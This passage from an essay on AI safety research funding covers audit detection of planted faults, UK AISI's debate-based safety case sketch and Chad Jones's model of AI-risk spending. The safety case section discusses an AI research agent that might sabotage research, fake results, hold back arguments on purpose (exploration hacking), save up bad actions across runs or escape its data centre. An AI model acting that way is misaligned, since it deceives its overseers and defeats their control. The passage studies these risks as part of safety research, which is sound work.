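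These figures also limit how much the funder should pay for the study. Suppose the funder has $100 million and each agenda's effect is proportional to the money it gets. A certain answer is worth up to $41 million, because the remaining $59 million would then achieve as much as $100 million would without the study. For the study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is about $29 million. Likewise, if waiting for a certain answer would reduce what the agendas could achieve by more than 41%, the funder should start agenda 2 now.

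### Could partial transparency be enough?

Ely and Szentes's theorem, in which faulty machines spread because the smallest faults escape detection, raises a question of this kind. They wrote it with the work of Stuart Russell in mind, a computer scientist who hopes to build AI that learns human values. They say a central theme of his approach is that nobody can expect to understand an AI fully in advance, so people should concentrate on controlling what it does. If the theorem applies to real AI, controlling what it does won't be enough.

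The answer affects which research to fund. If partial transparency can suffice, better audits are worth funding. If it can't, better audits only delay the problem, and it makes more sense to fund work on protecting sound copies of AI systems and reinstalling them regularly.

Researchers could test this by planting faults of different sizes in AI systems and measuring how fast an audit's detection rate falls as the faults get smaller. Suppose an audit catches 4% of faults of a certain size. If it catches 2% of faults half as large, the detection rate has halved along with the advantage a fault gives, so audits might contain even very small faults. If it catches only 1%, the detection rate has fallen to a quarter while the advantage has halved, and sufficiently small faults will get through and spread. The two cases would be easy to tell apart in 2,000 trials with the smaller faults, because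 the audit would catch about 40 in the first case and 20 in the second.

The experiment couldn't prove that audits are enough, because the theorem concerns faults smaller than any that researchers could test. A bad result would be more informative, since it would show that the problem starts at sizes people can already measure. The question will become more urgent as AI systems take over the design of their successors and companies can no longer protect themselves by copying from a stored file.

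### Using a safety case to find missing research

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looks for missing research by sketching safety cases, the structured arguments that companies have begun to write for their systems. A sketch sets out the argument a developer would need to make, even if some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Each claim that could be false is a way for the disaster to happen, so a sketch resembles a failure path in reverse.

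*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks of human work in that time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

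The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges which is right, and training rewards the systems based on the verdict. The human may be unable to check a whole research paper but can still judge a narrow point on which the two systems disagree. The developer hopes that honesty becomes the winning strategy, because each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

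The safety case rests on four claims, and Buhl and colleagues found something missing under each of them.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play | A way to show that it isn't holding back good arguments |
| An AI that plays this well is nearly always honest | Proof that flawed but very complicated arguments can't win, and evidence that human judges make few systematic mistakes |
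| It stays honest while in use | A method for settings where even a few mistakes would be disastrous |
| Its few remaining errors can't cause serious harm | Assurance that it can't coordinate its errors from one run to the next |

The gap under the first claim is called exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what an AI tries, so an AI that never makes a good argument will never learn to make it. It might avoid the argument on purpose, to hide it from people. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they suggest tests. For instance, developers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding much back.

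The fourth claim still lacks evidence, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and it needs ten bad actions in the same run to sabotage a paper. It makes one bad action per run on average, so if these occur at random, the chance of ten in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent that could save up its bad actions over ten runs would have enough to sabotage one paper. The company can rely on the calculation only if resetting the data centre prevents the agent from doing this.

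The second claim also requires the outcome of a debate to stay the same when the probabilities the debaters assign change slightly. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support this, so they left the space for evidence blank. They also found the experimental evidence limited. Debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but experiments haven't shown the same benefit when the debaters had little or no such advantage. Most of the experiments used the same set of reading-comprehension questions. An obvious next project is to test debate on research problems where the judge can see everything the debaters see.

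Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their sketch is still useful because each gap in it is small enough for someone else to work on. In a post about its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team says it wants to turn such gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and pay experts in those fields to solve them. A mathematician could work on flawed arguments in debates without first forming an opinion on whether AI will take over the world. The team thinks the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

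### Jones's model of how much to spend

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford made "Modelling Advanced AI" a topic in its research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*. It invited decision theorists to study how a single AI system would behave and game theorists to study how several would interact. The institute also wanted rigorous accounts of particular dangers, including careful arguments that a danger is not real. But it noted that even an accurate account of AI risk doesn't settle whether reducing it should be a priority, because work on other dangers needs money too.

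Chad Jones, the economist whose growth model Cowen had rejected, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

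At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (roughly $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this is 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3%.

Those sums would buy complete safety, but money may remove only part of the risk. Jones therefore adds a mitigation function, which gives the risk that remains after spending. In terms of yearly spending, it is

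risk = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*Ts*)].

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the share of that risk that money could ever remove. The country spends a share *s* of its GDP each year for *T* years. Spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction *ξ* of the removable risk.

In Jones's main case, *δ*₀ is 1%, *φ* and *ξ* are both 0.5, and *T* is 10 years. Half of the 1% is removable. Spending 10% of GDP a year adds up to one year's GDP over the ten years, which halves the removable part and reduces the total risk to 0.75%. Spending 20% a year halves the removable part again, but reduces the total only to 0.625%. Each further dollar reduces the risk by less, and people feel its loss more because they have less left to live on. The best level of spending is where the benefit of another dollar equals the loss from spending it, which Jones calculates to be 15.8% of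 GDP a year.

Nobody knows the true inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results for his main set of ranges and two variations.

| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where it is at least 1% | Runs where it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, counting only people alive now | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
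| Same risk, also counting as many future people as are alive now | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of 0–10%, counting only people alive now | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones suggested that a tax on the chips used for AI could pay for safety research.

The case for large spending doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't rely on arguments about future generations, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

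### When the best spending is nothing

The best spending is zero when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *W* is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, *W* is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If a year's GDP eliminated only 10% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the product would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%. A government can therefore take AI risk seriously and still be right to spend nothing, if it has nothing effective to buy.

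But the 10 in this formula appears to be a mistake. In the main case, Americans would spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 to each person. In his introduction, Jones divides the value of safety by the number of years people pay for it. But his equations seem to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, and only one year when calculating what people give up.

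If we count all ten years of the cost, the first dollar in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's answers then apply to risks ten times as large. His answer for a 0.5% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year, becomes the answer for a 5% risk, and his answer for a 1% risk, 15.8%, becomes the answer for a 10% risk. The averages in the table would also fall.

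Large spending would still make sense at the levels of risk that many AI researchers estimate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones also told Gilson that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action, but after the correction this is true only if the spending is much more effective than in his main case, or if we also count future generations.

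In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness and transparency but thought it less clear what the money would buy than it had been in the pandemic. This objection is serious because *ξ* strongly affects whether the best choice is to spend nothing or hundreds of billions, and Jones had no data from which to estimate it. A government could start with 0.1% of GDP, about $31 billion a year, and measure what it achieved before deciding whether to spend more. Jones's model doesn't include this option, since people in it choose their spending once and learn nothing along the way. Lashkari also recommended a model in which information arrives over time.

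He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from the speed of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If a safety rule delays a useful medicine by a year, the harm from that delay doesn't appear in any safety budget. He asked about catastrophes that don't kill people, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power. A calculation based on the value of a life can't assign a monetary value to those.

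Finally, Lashkari suggested that a government that doesn't trust its probability estimates could choose the policy with the best result under the worst plausible probability, instead of averaging over them. If the plausible range for the risk runs from 0.1% to 5%, it would plan for 5%. This rule is reasonable for someone who fears extinction above all, but the plan then depends on who decides what counts as plausible.

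### Do models draw research to what is easy to model?

Deaths, test scores and computer chips are much easier to put into equations than the loss of political freedom, so a funder who relies on models may neglect whatever is hard to model. Jones's calculation and the debate sketch both have this weakness. In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues chose a setting where a few mistakes do little damage and excluded questions that involve value judgements. They also worked through only one of the three ways they identified for the agent to cause harm, leaving out malicious code in its output and its escape from the data centre.

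In its call for research proposals, UK AISI says it describes some topics in more detail than others, largely because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. It warns applicants not to treat detail as a sign of importance. This is good advice, but it is easier to apply for funding to solve a problem that someone has already described precisely.

One reply is that research drifts in this direction anyway. UK AISI's alignment team argues that people struggle to see which problems are most critical, so they choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that matter more. A written model can counteract this by showing what is missing. For example, the blank space in the debate sketch marks a piece of evidence the argument needs, and a researcher who only wanted a tractable problem might never have noticed that need.

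The reply works for gaps inside a model, but not for dangers that no model includes, because nothing shows that they are missing. To find those, a funder could check whether any model covers each path on a list of failure paths, such as the five families in the Windows on Theory essay. It could also reserve part of its budget for paths described only in prose, such as Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. The first grant for that path might pay someone to work out what to measure.

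### Has any model changed what people fund?

There is little evidence that models have changed research portfolios. The clearest case is the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues report that writing it gave them research ideas and formed the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's agenda. A member of the team wrote in the comments on the agenda post that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem. UK AISI also pays outside researchers through a programme called the Alignment Project. Its page for the programme lists flawed human judgement, one of the gaps in the sketch, as a subject.

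But UK AISI might well have funded much of this work without the sketch. Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, had helped propose debate as a safety method in 2018. The team says the problems were not new, and that the sketch mainly clarified what a solution would have to do. The people who wrote the safety case were also involved in funding. In a 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau said his team was trying both to develop safety cases and to fund alignment research. Stronger evidence would be a funder changing its plans because of a model written by someone else.

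Outside scrutiny of these arguments has also been limited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases by UK AISI, AI companies and others, and notes that none of it has gone through formal peer review. An error in a safety case could therefore misdirect grants for some time before anyone noticed.

Jones's model has had no obvious effect on budgets. In January 2026, ten months after the date on his paper, he told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

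A funder could test whether a model changes its decisions by listing its intended grants before seeing the model and again afterwards. If 18 of 20 grants stay the same, the model has changed at most a tenth of the portfolio. A few years later, the funder could ask reviewers to judge all the finished projects without telling them which two it added because of the model.
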